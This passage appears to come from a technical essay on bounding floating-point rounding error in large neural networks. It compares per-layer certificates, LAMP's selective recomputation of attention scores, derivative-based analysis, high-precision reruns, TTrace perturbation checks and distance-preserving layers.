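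A certificate for a single layer avoids the accumulation of error across layers because it takes the layer's actual inputs as exact and bounds only the error that the layer adds. The wide layer then needs 20 fractional bits on its inputs for ten on its output, however deep the network is. Such certificates can detect a faulty matrix routine or compare two processors layer by layer, but they do not bound the error of the final answer.

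*LAMP* (Budzinskiy, Gloser and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar local analysis to decide where extra precision is worthwhile. It first computes the attention scores in GPT-2 XL with low-precision sums, then finds the scores whose errors softmax would amplify most and recomputes those in single precision. Recomputing 0.9 percent of the scores made sums with seven bits after the binary point as accurate as sums with ten. Recomputing the same number of randomly chosen scores had no effect, and choosing the scores with the most cancellation did not help either.

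The paper reports an average of 8.9 bits per score, but that calculation uses a recomputation rate of 8.3 percent. At 0.9 percent, the average would be about 7.2 bits. The low-precision sums were simulated, so the paper has no measured time savings. The method improves accuracy but doesn't guarantee a bound on the output.

Smaller input regions tighten the ranges and can fix which ReLUs are active, so that an analysis can account for cancellation between paths. Tirpankar and colleagues' tool uses derivatives to account for this cancellation, but the 6.4-billion-weight model performs about 13 billion operations per token, roughly 3,000 times as many as their largest test. They report that analyzing roughly 4 million operations takes about an hour on a desktop computer. At that rate, the analysis would take more than four months per token.

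A simpler option for a single text is to repeat the run with so many bits that even the pessimistic bound is small. The 32-block model has about 128 matrices in sequence, so at ten bits each, roughly 1,300 bits would be enough for the matrix products. A number of that length fills 41 words of 32 bits, so multiplying it by a stored 16-bit weight takes 41 word multiplications, or about 260 billion per token for the whole model. A processor that performs ten billion a second would need under half a minute per token. Attention and normalization would add to this, but the check looks practical for selected texts. It would give the actual error of the deployed run almost exactly, though only for that text.

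*TTrace* uses a check that requires less computation. It perturbs the input slightly and uses the change in the results to estimate how much rounding error to expect. A difference much larger than this estimate suggests a programming mistake. Because the threshold is only an estimate, passing the test doesn't prove that the results are accurate.

Changing the network may be the most promising way to get a bound for all inputs. If no layer can increase the distance between two vectors, errors from different layers only add up. Suppose each of 126 layers of width 4,096 adds an error of at most e to every entry. The error vector of one layer then has a length of at most 64e, and the final error is at most 126 · 64e, or about 8,100e. This is a loss of 13 bits in total, compared with 1,260 under the Popinns rule. However, the weights must be restricted, which may make the network less capable,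 and existing language models do not satisfy the restriction.
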